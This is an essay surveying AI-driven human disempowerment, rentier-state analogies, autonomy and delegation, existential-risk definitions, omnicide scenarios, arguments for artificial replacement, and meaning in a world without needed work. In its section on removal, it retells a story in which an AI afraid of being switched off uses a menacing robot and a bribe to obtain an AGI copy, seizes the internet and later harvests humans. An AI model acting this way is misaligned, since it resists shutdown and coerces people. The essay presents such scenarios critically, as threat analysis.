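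The resulting state might look like an improvement, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, and citizens would need AI systems to explain those laws. Kaczynski described a similar drift and attributed it to the growing complexity of decisions. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state would also be losing its reasons to listen to its citizens.

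### Why the losses might add up and last

Kulveit and colleagues argue that industries can influence governments just as effectively as governments can correct industries through regulation. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profited from replacing people could do the same, and then grow richer under the resulting laws.

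If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would have money again but would depend on the state for it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose collecting the money through a surcharge on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer one dollar for tokens would owe ten cents to the country where the customer used them, even if the company's computers were elsewhere. Because the state would no longer need people's taxes, they would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain leverage over them by controlling their income.

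Other remedies have the same drawback. A state asked to protect people from manipulative AI gains power over what they read and watch, and deciding more by referendum gives power over the state to whoever shapes public opinion. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes treating AI as a commons and favouring tools over systems that act by themselves. That would spread control more widely, as in Brain's Australian settlement, but a country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals.

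Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence permanently because their usual way of regaining it depends on being needed. Even the worst regimes and ideologies of the past relied on human beings, and eventually collapsed if they failed to keep enough of them alive and willing. A state with automated farms, tax revenue and police wouldn't rely on people in this way, and it might detect a revolt before it began. Kulveit and colleagues would call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

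The least secure claim in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that the loss of human influence would be permanent. The paper shows that recovery would become harder, but rulers could still fall out with one another, and automated systems could still fail. It also argues that people can prevent the loss if they act in time, for example by tracking how many major decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and developing AI delegates that argue for the people they represent. It describes rules that merely limit AI as likely stopgaps, because the more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss.

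### States that live on oil

No state depends on AI revenue yet, but several depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call a state a *rentier state* if its income comes mainly from a resource rather than from taxes on its citizens' work. Such states often do worse than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have a similar effect everywhere. Their summary predicts that powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI generates more income than workers do. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago quotes Laine as saying that such AI would make existing powers "more effective and entrenched".

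Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claim that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries where citizens get free schooling and health care. In terms of the four questions in the first section, these Gulf states provide for their citizens but don't give them control, since citizens cannot vote their rulers out. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would go hungry. However, rulers may be generous partly because they fear unrest, and automated police could reduce that fear.

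Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons before they found oil. When they followed each country over time, they found no sign that oil made it less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then divided the same data by date and found that oil had held back moves towards democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

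If Andersen and Ross are right, oil frees rulers from depending on their citizens when the rulers collect the money themselves. AI revenue would go first to companies, so the comparison fits best where a state owns the companies or taxes them heavily. The comparison is also weaker because oil keeps much of its value in the ground, while an AI company has to keep offering better or cheaper systems than its rivals. That competition would help ordinary people only if the companies were competing for them as customers.

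Norway shows that a country can have a great deal of oil without its people losing their influence. Drago and Laine count it among rentier states, but it puts its oil revenue into a public fund, limits how much the government may spend from it each year, and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world.

But Norway isn't a test of the central premise, because the Norwegian state still needs its people. Most adults there have jobs, and the oil fund pays for well under half of the government's budget. When Norway found oil in 1969, its parliament was also a century and a half old, and women had been able to vote for more than fifty years. In 2006, Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik reported that resource wealth went with slow growth mainly in countries with weak institutions. Their finding is about growth, not political rights, but it fits the view that Norway's older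 institutions protected it. A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, which are often compared in this debate, differ in too many ways to prove that institutions made the difference.

Even if institutions did protect Norway, the country built them while it depended on its farmers, fishermen and sailors, and nobody knows how long they would last if it stopped depending on anyone. Venezuela had oil revenue and held competitive elections for about forty years after 1958, but its elections then stopped being competitive.

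Pensioners in rich democracies may be a better test of what happens to people whose labour nobody needs. Their governments spend heavily on their pensions and medical care, and many pensioners receive more than they pay in tax. Pensioners can vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. This suggests that votes and affection can protect people who aren't needed for their work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that most of the people around pensioners are still needed, and that no country has yet had its whole population in the pensioners' position.

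### Resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these scenarios leave out how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has described a similar build-up of smaller harms. He argues that all the feedback in both scenarios is reinforcing, so each loss leads to further losses. Real societies also contain feedback that works against a change, as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm. People notice that a technology is hurting them, get angry and organise.

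Jedlička traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He counters this view by citing the historian Alex Roland, who says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička then describes several ways people could change the course of AI.

People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Workers who blame AI for their dismissal may likewise turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. The reaction to AI could therefore come suddenly, and long before machines can do everything.

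Beliefs can also turn into movements. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to spoil the data companies train their models on. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that the workers under threat today are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

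He also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and market regulation, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. An early political decision can fix a technology's course for a long time, as the British Parliament's did when it set the width of railway tracks in 1846.

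People's feelings about AI may also divide them. In a study by Nozawa and colleagues that Jedlička cites, children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and used them for comfort while their mothers were away. Some people who grow up with such machines may defend them, while others may show what psychologists call *reactance*, an urge to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking from them.

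Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which merely expecting very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before such AI exists, and might prevent it from being built. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent the disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope theirs will.

Jedlička's charge that they consider only reinforcing feedback is somewhat unfair. They ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they discuss regulation, redistribution and democratic reform at length. But they say little about protest and revolt, except that a state equipped with AI could suppress them. Jedlička is right that a gradual loss of power without resistance would be historically unusual.

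A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can answer that much resistance has succeeded because somebody needed the people who resisted. The screenwriters' strike lasted 148 days and hurt the studios because they couldn't easily get scripts elsewhere. If machines could have written equally good scripts, the studios could have waited indefinitely. The Luddites fared worse, as the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Differences between countries may not help either, if those that hold back lose ground to the others.

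Jedlička also concedes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, that people could lose control of AI permanently even in peaceful conditions, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anyone revolted. He doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed or specify when it would. His examples make a smooth decline less plausible, but they don't show that people would win. Much depends on timing, because people have the most leverage while others still need their work, which may be before most of them see a reason to use that leverage.

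### Surrendering choices for convenience

People can also lose agency in their own lives, with no change in how their country works. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI far more intelligent than any person that acts in humanity's best interests. He thinks people would still lose their autonomy, by handing the AI one decision after another because they were tired, busy or sure that it would choose better.

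Krook sees the beginnings of this in software that picks people's songs, films and purchases. The dating app Tinder has tested a service that chooses matches for its users, and the founder of Bumble, a rival, has suggested letting chatbots "date each other" first. In one survey that Krook cites, 23.1% of students reported having ChatGPT draft their assignments. People can have very good reasons for handing over a decision. A study of insurance claims found that Waymo's driverless cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Krook then imagines a car with safety settings so strict that it won't drive to a best friend's birthday party because it is raining.

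Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian make decisions for someone it considers unable to make them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work and much of her private life, though she was well enough to perform on tour. Krook fears that an AI could become the guardian of all of humanity, and that people's ability to decide for themselves would weaken from lack of use, as Bainbridge described in plant operators.

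He holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, but also that at some point it would be illogical for people to go on making their own, worse decisions. These claims are in tension, because if autonomy matters that much, keeping it would never be illogical. One can resolve the tension by looking at decisions one at a time. Letting an app choose tonight's dinner takes away almost no autonomy and saves some trouble, and the same is true of each later choice, though the total loss may be large.

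Krook's evidence mostly concerns small choices, and some of it suggests that people are less willing to rely on AI when more is at stake. In another survey he cites, people were willing to use a language model for advice on property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not on divorce or civil proceedings.

Krook discusses the "happy slave" to show that comfort can't make up for lost freedom. Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were content, but Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, saying that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. Douglass's testimony refutes the claim that they were happy, but it leaves open whether people who really were happy under a kind master would still be missing something.

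### Freedom under a kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends the idea of freedom as *non-domination*, which is older than the view, held by many people, that a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with her. One party dominates another if it has the power to interfere at will in choices the other could otherwise make, whether or not it ever uses that power. A slave whose master never gives an order suffers no interference, but she is unfree because he could start tomorrow and she couldn't stop him. Krook relies on the same idea when he describes a free person as one who is not "subject to the arbitrary power of another".

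In a later book, *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but under the law and customs of the time he could forbid any of it. She therefore has to keep him in a good mood. The people of the preserve are in Nora's position, and so is anyone in the Culture if nothing could stop the Minds from turning on them.

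The implications of Pettit's view are less clear for a machine that couldn't turn on anyone. In 1997 he called power arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people affected. An AI whose design forced it to respect them might not hold arbitrary power. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he asks instead whether the people affected control the power themselves. Asimov's Machines fail this test, however reliable their concern for humanity, because nobody can check or overrule them.

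Domination is also a relation between agents. A person or company usually controls an AI system, so the relation can exist even if the system itself is not an agent, as some people would insist. Krook cites the complaint of Jack Conte, head of the subscription company Patreon, that online platforms increasingly ignore which accounts their users have chosen to follow and show them whatever seems likely to hold their attention. On Pettit's view, an assistant that runs someone's life perfectly still leaves her unfree if its owner can change its aims and she has no way to object or leave.

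Somebody who cares only about how well people's lives go may not mind the loss of agency. If Torvald, the indulgent husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, could never change, it is fair to ask what freedom would add to his wife Nora's comfort. Pettit would say it adds the standing to look others in the eye without fear or deference, which is his test of freedom.

### When delegation is harmless

Nobody could live without delegating. Most people couldn't build their own house or repair their own car, but they seem no less free for it, because they can dismiss the builder or go to another garage. By this reasoning, delegation does no harm as long as people can take back the decisions they hand over. Britney Spears eventually regained control of her own affairs, but she needed a judge outside the conservatorship and enough ability left to manage them. If an AI were humanity's guardian, there might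 be no such judge.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, lists five capacities people need to take a decision back. He assumes an AI that carries out every task flawlessly but has no authority to decide what the task should be, so that his argument doesn't depend on today's AI making mistakes. The table applies his list to the hospital from the first section, using invented examples.

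| Capacity | What people must still be able to do | How they could lose it in the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-setting | Decide what the system is for, and change it | The system aims at short stays, and nobody has the authority to change the aim |
| Reason-giving | Get reasons that they can understand and test | A patient sees her risk score, but nobody can tell her why it should decide her treatment |
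| Contestability | Challenge a decision with a real chance of changing it | The system that made the decision also handles the complaint |
| Refusal and revision | Say no without a penalty, and rebuild the practice | Patients who refuse the machine have to wait a year |
| Participation | Practise judgement together with others | Doctors no longer discuss cases, so none of them learns what a good decision looks like |

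Yao calls the loss of these capacities *capacity dissolution* and distinguishes it from ordinary loss of skill. A doctor who stops calculating doses by hand has lost a skill, but her work remains answerable to someone if she can still recognise an absurd dose and stop it. Capacity dissolution is hard to notice because results often improve while it happens. The discharge letters get clearer every year, and the problem appears only when a patient asks why she was sent home and nobody knows.

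Individuals don't need all five capacities for every system they depend on. Yao compares AI to representative government, in which citizens let others write the laws. Citizens still rule themselves because they can criticise and replace their representatives, with help from journalists, courts and opposition parties. With AI, some people would need to understand the systems, others would need to be able to explain them, and those affected would need a way to reach both.

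Yao's list is a proposal that he doesn't claim to have tested. He also sets aside the hardest case by assuming that the AI has no authority over goals. Someone might object that a wise enough AI would choose better goals than people do, even by people's own standards. One could answer with Pettit's distinction between being wise and being under people's control, but that will persuade only those who already value control for its own sake.

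Yao's conditions don't require people to improve the results, so the commune's members could meet the conditions and still be optional. But they would have to use their control to keep it, because after fifty years of approving everything the machines proposed, they might still have the right to refuse but no longer know when to. To stay in practice, they would have to make some decisions themselves and accept a worse harvest now and then.

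## How these futures differ from human extinction

The members of the commune could permanently lose control of their machines without anybody dying. Philosophers who study the worst things that could happen to humanity still put such a loss in the same class as extinction. Only some futures in which people are optional belong in that class, and a few might also end in extinction.

### Catastrophes that everyone survives

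Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers disasters with survivors. In one of his examples, a world government uses surveillance or mind control to make itself impossible to overthrow, and then stops all progress. He compares it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel whose citizens are mostly healthy, well fed and content. In another example, a small group controls the first superintelligent machine, and the whole future reflects that group's peculiar values.

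A loss counts as an existential disaster only if it is permanent. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in: one without people, one without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation continues in a terrible form "with little or no value". Machines could keep such a dystopia running indefinitely, whether or not they needed human help.

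Neither definition handles permanent but pleasant futures well. In 2002 Bostrom measured humanity's potential partly by whether people could become posthuman, with abilities far beyond anyone's today. By that measure, a commune that fed everyone and governed itself well might count as a catastrophe if it could never become anything else. Under Ord's description, Banks's Culture wouldn't be a dystopia even if nobody could ever overrule the Minds, because life there hardly has "little or no value".

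### Influence today and the chance of losing it for good

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the loss of control as a separate catastrophe from extinction and from an irreparable collapse of civilisation. *Permanent disempowerment* means that people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may still be numerous and prosperous. If a realistic way remains, the disempowerment is *reversible*.

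Two quantities help distinguish these futures from human extinction. H is the influence people have at a given moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q is the probability that people will avoid losing their influence permanently, given some hazardous process such as handing more and more decisions to machines, so a high Q is good. Nobody knows how to measure either, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer H only as shorthand.

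Suppose, with invented figures, that a famine frightens the commune's assemblies into handing every decision to the machines for ten years. H is about 0.1 during those years, but the members keep the keys to the power stations, go on training people to run them, and have a second set of machines that will enforce the deadline. If 95 out of 100 communes in this position would regain their power or keep what they had, Q is 0.95.

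A neighbouring commune has had no famine and is freer today than the first, but it is in much greater danger of losing its influence for good. Its assemblies meet every week and often overrule the machines, so H is 0.8. The assemblies have also put the machines in charge of the armed robots and the vote count, and no longer train anyone to manage without the machines. If only 40 out of 100 such communes would keep or regain their influence, Q is 0.4.

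Fifty years without control wouldn't prove that people had lost it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that one would also need a reason why recovery would stay out of reach. Philosophers disagree about when to call such a situation a catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether the word should apply only to outcomes that actually occur or also to an event that sharply worsens humanity's prospects. By the second standard, the neighbouring commune might have suffered a catastrophe when it gave away the armed robots, even if it later recovered by luck.

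H also leaves open how influence is shared. If a few hundred owners controlled all the robots and everyone else lived in Brain's dormitories, some humans would be firmly in charge, but most people would be as powerless as the inhabitants of the preserve.

So people can be optional without any catastrophe. Whether a future is a catastrophe depends on whether people can still change course and, for Ord, on how good their lives are if they can't. Each arrangement in the table is assumed to cover the whole world.

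| Future | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
| --- | --- |
| The commune | No, as long as its members can still change course |
| The commune during its ten-year handover | No, if its members really can take control back |
| The preserve, for ever | Yes for Sienicki and Sienicki; for Ord, only if life there has little value |
| The dormitories, for ever | Yes, unless the owners' influence counts as humanity's |
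| The repair town, for ever | Yes, although people are needed there |

### Priced out of land and energy

A future that isn't a catastrophe could still turn into one. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell five stories of *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all human beings. They offer the stories as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts. In the first, robots take over the workforce, and nobody sets out to kill humanity:

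1. Language models take over business correspondence, because they are cleverer and more patient than the staff.
2. Humanoid robots become common as assistants and friends, until about 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities are robots.
3. Many people decide that the robots are conscious. More and more countries give some of them the same legal rights as people, and some forbid owning the most intelligent ones, as a form of slavery.
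4. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, and in some countries the systems later hold office themselves.
5. Robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all the work and become the main customers too, so people are a minority of both consumers and voters.
6. In one region after another, solar panels and other equipment for machines bring in more money than crops do, and farming stops. In some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines.
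7. People protest, but nobody depends on them. Machines kill the violent protesters as pests, and most other people starve or die of other side effects within a few years.

The story puts the second step in 2027, which already looks too early. In a city of eight million people, 2% would be about 160,000 robots, roughly twelve times as many humanoids as manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025. But a delay wouldn't make the later steps less likely.

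People starve in this story because the robots keep or give away what they earn. If people owned the robots, the income from the solar panels would go to people, who would spend some of it on food and so make farming profitable. Property rights could therefore prevent the starvation if ownership were widespread, and so could Moravec's tax on robot companies. But somebody has to enforce rights and taxes, and by the fifth step most voters are robots, who could change the law. People would have to keep control of the legislature and the courts as well as their shares.

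Machines that value people would also prevent it, and the robots in the story should be that kind. They are patient, attentive friends and have pledged to give their earnings to charity, so one would expect a few of them to buy food for starving people. A robot might be trained to seem friendly without caring about anyone, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain what happened to the friendships or the charity.

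The last step also stops short of extinction, since it kills most people but not all. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that anyone who argues that humans would go extinct has much more to explain. People live in very different places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so something must also kill the last herders and fishermen. In this story, machines would presumably have to cover or poison nearly all the land and sea.

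### Removed or neglected

When the machines kill the protesters, they are doing more than outbidding people for land. Whoever holds power could also deliberately get rid of people or stop looking after them. For example, a city's machines might stop repairing the drinking water pipes because machines don't drink water.

Critch and Tsimerman describe the deliberate removal of people in another of their stories. People fear AGI, so they confine it to special buildings and let it affect only those who have agreed to deal with it. AGI systems run companies from inside these buildings, while employees outside carry out instructions that robots could follow just as well if the law allowed it. An AI at a social media company starts to worry that somebody might switch it off. It sends a slightly menacing robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company and gets a copy of the AGI. The two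 systems take over the internet and many robots, and win a world war with the help of people who side with them.

The survivors then live much as people do in the preserve. Their lives are pleasant and entertaining, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them calm. The AGI systems quietly build enough robots to run an economy without people. Once that economy is in place, the AGI systems begin to harvest living things, including the survivors, as fuel and building material.

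In this story, being needed protects people until the robots are ready. But a lack of usefulness isn't by itself a reason for anyone to kill them. Most cats catch no mice, and their owners feed them anyway. The machines in the story kill people because they want the material and don't care about the people. Machines that valued people for their own sake would not do this, even if people were of no use to them.

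If the machines didn't value people, the only remaining protection would be human control over the machines. The survivors never notice the new robot economy because they no longer have the power to investigate it. Inspectors who could enter the factories and cut off the electricity might have stopped it. Property rights would offer little protection, because nothing would oblige the ruling machines to respect them.

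Permanent disempowerment can raise the risk of extinction even under kind rulers, because people can do nothing if the rulers change. Suppose the preserve's administration has a 1% chance each century of turning against its people or forgetting about them. Their chance of surviving 100 centuries is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. The commune might run the same risk from its machines, but its members could notice a fault and correct it.

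### Too few births

People could also die out by having too few children, without anyone harming them. Critch and Tsimerman leave this out because they focus on killing, and apologise in case the omission is a mistake. In 2002, Bostrom thought a gradual loss of fertility and a collective decision to stop having children were both too unlikely to include among his causes of extinction.

Extinction through low birth rates would be slow, but it wouldn't require everyone to stop having children. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that a population eventually vanishes if its birth rate stays below replacement, and that one with too little genetic diversity may die out sooner. Estimates of the smallest population that could last range from 150 people to 40,000. Replacement requires about 2.1 children per woman. At 1.4, each generation is two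 thirds the size of the one before, so eight billion people would shrink to 40,000 in about 30 generations, or 900 years. At 0.7, roughly South Korea's rate in 2023, it would take about 11 generations.

It isn't clear that making people optional would push birth rates down. Parents would no longer need children to support them in old age, and some people might prefer a machine's company to a spouse's. But parents would have far more time, and robots could get up at night with the baby.

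Low birth rates would have a hard time bringing the population to zero, because some families have many more children than others. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have large families, and their numbers double about every twenty years. If even one such group kept its customs, its descendants would eventually make up most of the shrinking population, which would then start to grow. If people kept control, they would also have centuries to notice the decline and make it easier to raise children. Property rights wouldn't prevent the decline, and kind machines might speed it up by being good company. Torres imagines an extreme case in which a superintelligent AI persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out within 120 years.

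### How bad each outcome would be

Extinction through starvation or deliberate killing would cut short more than eight billion lives, but nobody would have to die early in the preserve or in a world with too few births. People in the preserve might also have lives well worth living, and their descendants could go on living there. Good lives are less certain in the repair town. Humanity can't recover from extinction, but survivors have at least some chance of recovery, because they can rarely be sure that their disempowerment is permanent.

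How much each of these matters depends on one's view of future people. Torres separates "Going Extinct", the process, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows, as one might separate dying from being dead. On what Torres calls an *equivalence view*, only the process can be bad, because afterwards nobody is left to be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded from such a view that people have no duty to keep humanity going. Torres also holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

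On a *further-loss view*, what is missing after extinction also counts. On one version, what counts is the total welfare there will ever be. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held such a view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a disaster that kills 99% of people, and a disaster that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two disasters was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller disaster, because only the larger one rules out all later generations.

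Hypothetical outcomes show how much the rankings differ. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. Suppose each of these lives is worth one unit, and the rest of each present life is also worth one. The first column of figures counts only harm to people already alive, which is a strict version of the view that only harm to particular people matters. The second column counts both present and future people.

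| Outcome | Loss to people alive now | Loss of all welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines kill everyone | 8 billion | 500 trillion |
| Machines kill 99%, and the survivors' descendants recover fully after 1,000 years | 7.9 billion | 0.06 trillion |
| Everyone freely decides not to have children | 0 | 500 trillion |
| The preserve for ever, with lives half as good | 4 billion | 250 trillion |
| The preserve for ever, with lives as good as before | 0 | 0 |

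If only harm to people alive now counts, the two massacres are nearly equally bad and the childless world does no harm. If all welfare counts instead, the childless world is almost exactly as bad as killing everyone, and the preserve with mediocre lives is about 4,000 times worse than killing 7.9 billion people. Many would take that last result as a reason to doubt the method. If people had a 90% chance of escaping from that preserve early on, the expected loss would fall from 250 trillion to about 25 trillion.

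The zeros are doubtful too. People who knew they were the last might feel hopeless. Torres cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks many people would stop caring about much of what gives their lives value if they knew humanity was about to end. That would harm people alive at the time, so even an equivalence view could count it. The comfortable preserve scores zero because both columns measure only welfare. Pettit would say its people had lost their freedom, even if they felt good.

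### Replacement by worthy successors

The childless world looks different if other beings take humanity's place. Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that people should deliberately let such beings replace them.

He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, disease and unreasonable desires. He adds the principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes which individuals will exist.

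Shiller defends the principle by comparing it with one that many people already accept, the duty not to make the future worse. For example, it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small economic gain, even though the people who suffered would owe their existence to that choice. He sees no good way to separate this duty from a duty to make the future better. He concludes that, since land, energy and materials are limited, they should go to the beings who can have the best lives.

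He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't want to stop anyone having children. Each human generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial offspring for company. He calls this the "good and decent thing", but doesn't claim that people have a duty to do it.

Shiller considers whether medicine could improve people instead, but argues that designing a good mind from scratch is probably easier than repairing one that evolution produced, and that human bodies need a great deal of farmland. He answers the objection that the world would lose variety by arguing that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do. He would even accept keeping a few small human communities, where people would presumably be optional, so his argument doesn't strictly require extinction.

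Some writers wouldn't call such a replacement human extinction. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as saying that he uses "humanity" to include any new moral agents that people create. Torres warns that two people can therefore agree to prevent human extinction even though one wants *Homo sapiens* to survive and the other is happy to see it die out, provided that its successors are good enough.

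The main objection is that the successors might not feel anything. Shiller admits that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether people could ever know that they had created a mind. Asking the machines wouldn't settle the question, since in Critch and Tsimerman's first story many robots argue that they are sentient because somebody trained or asked them to. If the successors weren't conscious, people would have given up 500 trillion possible lives without creating any conscious lives in their place. Delaying the decision by a thousand years to study the question would take up only 0.01% of ten million years, a small loss by comparison.

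Some people would object to these futures even if they were certain that the robots were conscious. Conklin (2023) argues that people are obliged not to create beings whose interests outweigh their own, because such beings would endanger both humanity's survival and their own. Hoel thinks that the most neglected goal for the long-term future is keeping humanity human. Shiller suspects that attachment to one's own species is a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. But people can be attached to something without thinking it better than the alternatives. Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last, and parents who love their child don't want to exchange her for a happier one.

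## Philosophical arguments about meaning when effort is not needed

Suppose the commune's assemblies stay in charge permanently, nobody lacks anything and nobody dies young. Its members might still wonder what their days are for, because the harvest, the hospital's care and even the assemblies' decisions would be just as good without them. Philosophers treat this as a question about *meaning*, which is what makes a life worthwhile or significant. Meaning is distinct from pleasantness, and some comfortable lives seem to have much less of it than some hard ones.

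### The argument that meaning would be lost

The argument for loss has three premises:

1. A meaningful life requires achievement or contribution.
2. Both of these require that a person's effort make a difference.
3. Where machines do everything better, her effort makes none.

If all three are true, nobody in such a world has a meaningful life, however much she enjoys it.

According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the political theorist Gregory Conti fears that AI will destroy the opportunities for achievement through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. Agatonović (2025) makes a similar objection to Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, arguing that meaning and values in human life are intrinsically tied to work and that Bostrom overlooks this.

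The fear that people could be happy but lack meaning in a world where robots do what is needed assumes that meaning is more than a feeling. In 1970 the philosopher Richard Taylor discussed Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. Taylor imagined that the gods had given him an overwhelming desire to roll stones, and thought this would be enough to make his life meaningful. If he was right, a future drug could give people meaning by changing what they want. Susan Wolf replies in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a contented Sisyphus is still doing something worthless. She thinks meaning comes from loving things that deserve to be loved.

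### Whether effort has to change the outcome

Charles Darwin had been working on natural selection for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 that set out nearly the same theory. If Darwin had never lived, biologists would have had the basic idea from Wallace at about the same time. Darwin still achieved something, because he found the theory through his own skill and effort. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result. By that definition, something can be an achievement even if somebody else would have brought about the same result, and even if the result isn't valuable in itself.

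So a person can achieve things in a world that doesn't need her. Her position would differ from Darwin's, though, because he couldn't have looked up the answer. Part of what people admire in a discovery is that nobody knew it before, and that would be missing if she rediscovered a theory that any machine could already explain on request.

Contribution depends on the outcome. A nurse who wants to have helped her patient won't be satisfied with doing her job well if a robot would have done it just as well. In Restrepo's economic model, her work would still have some value because each hour of it frees a little compute for another use, but it is hard to imagine anyone finding enough meaning in that to make it central to their life.

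It is also doubtful that a meaningful life requires achievement or contribution. A woman in the last year of her life may be too ill to do anything for anybody. If she follows the news from a space telescope, listens to Schubert and loves her daughter, it would be harsh to call that year meaningless. A defender of the argument could answer that the year is part of a life in which she did a great deal, and that a whole life spent only appreciating things would be different.

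Bostrom discusses the work of Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life. According to Hammerton's review, Metz thinks a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and people couldn't produce value if all their effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than people have now, and asks why that wouldn't be enough.

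Bostrom also proposes that the meaning of a person's life is, roughly, a purpose that takes up much of that life, that she has strong reason to embrace, and whose justification comes from something beyond her everyday existence. A religious vocation is one example. Such a purpose could consist of devotion rather than production, so people might still have one in a world where nobody's effort is useful. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. A meaningful life without useful effort is therefore possible on one reasonable view, but Metz's followers can still disagree.

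### Why leisure is not an easy way out

Bostrom is not very worried about shallow redundancy, in which people lose only their jobs. He thinks they would need a culture that values enjoyment and appreciation more than usefulness and efficiency, and schools that prepare children for it. People could take up hobbies, sport, art, conversation and the spiritual life. Hammerton finds this answer persuasive.

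Deep redundancy is harder to escape because much of what people do in their free time also serves a purpose. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People get up, cook, exercise and tidy the house partly because something unpleasant will happen if they don't. Without any such needs, it is unclear what would structure their days.

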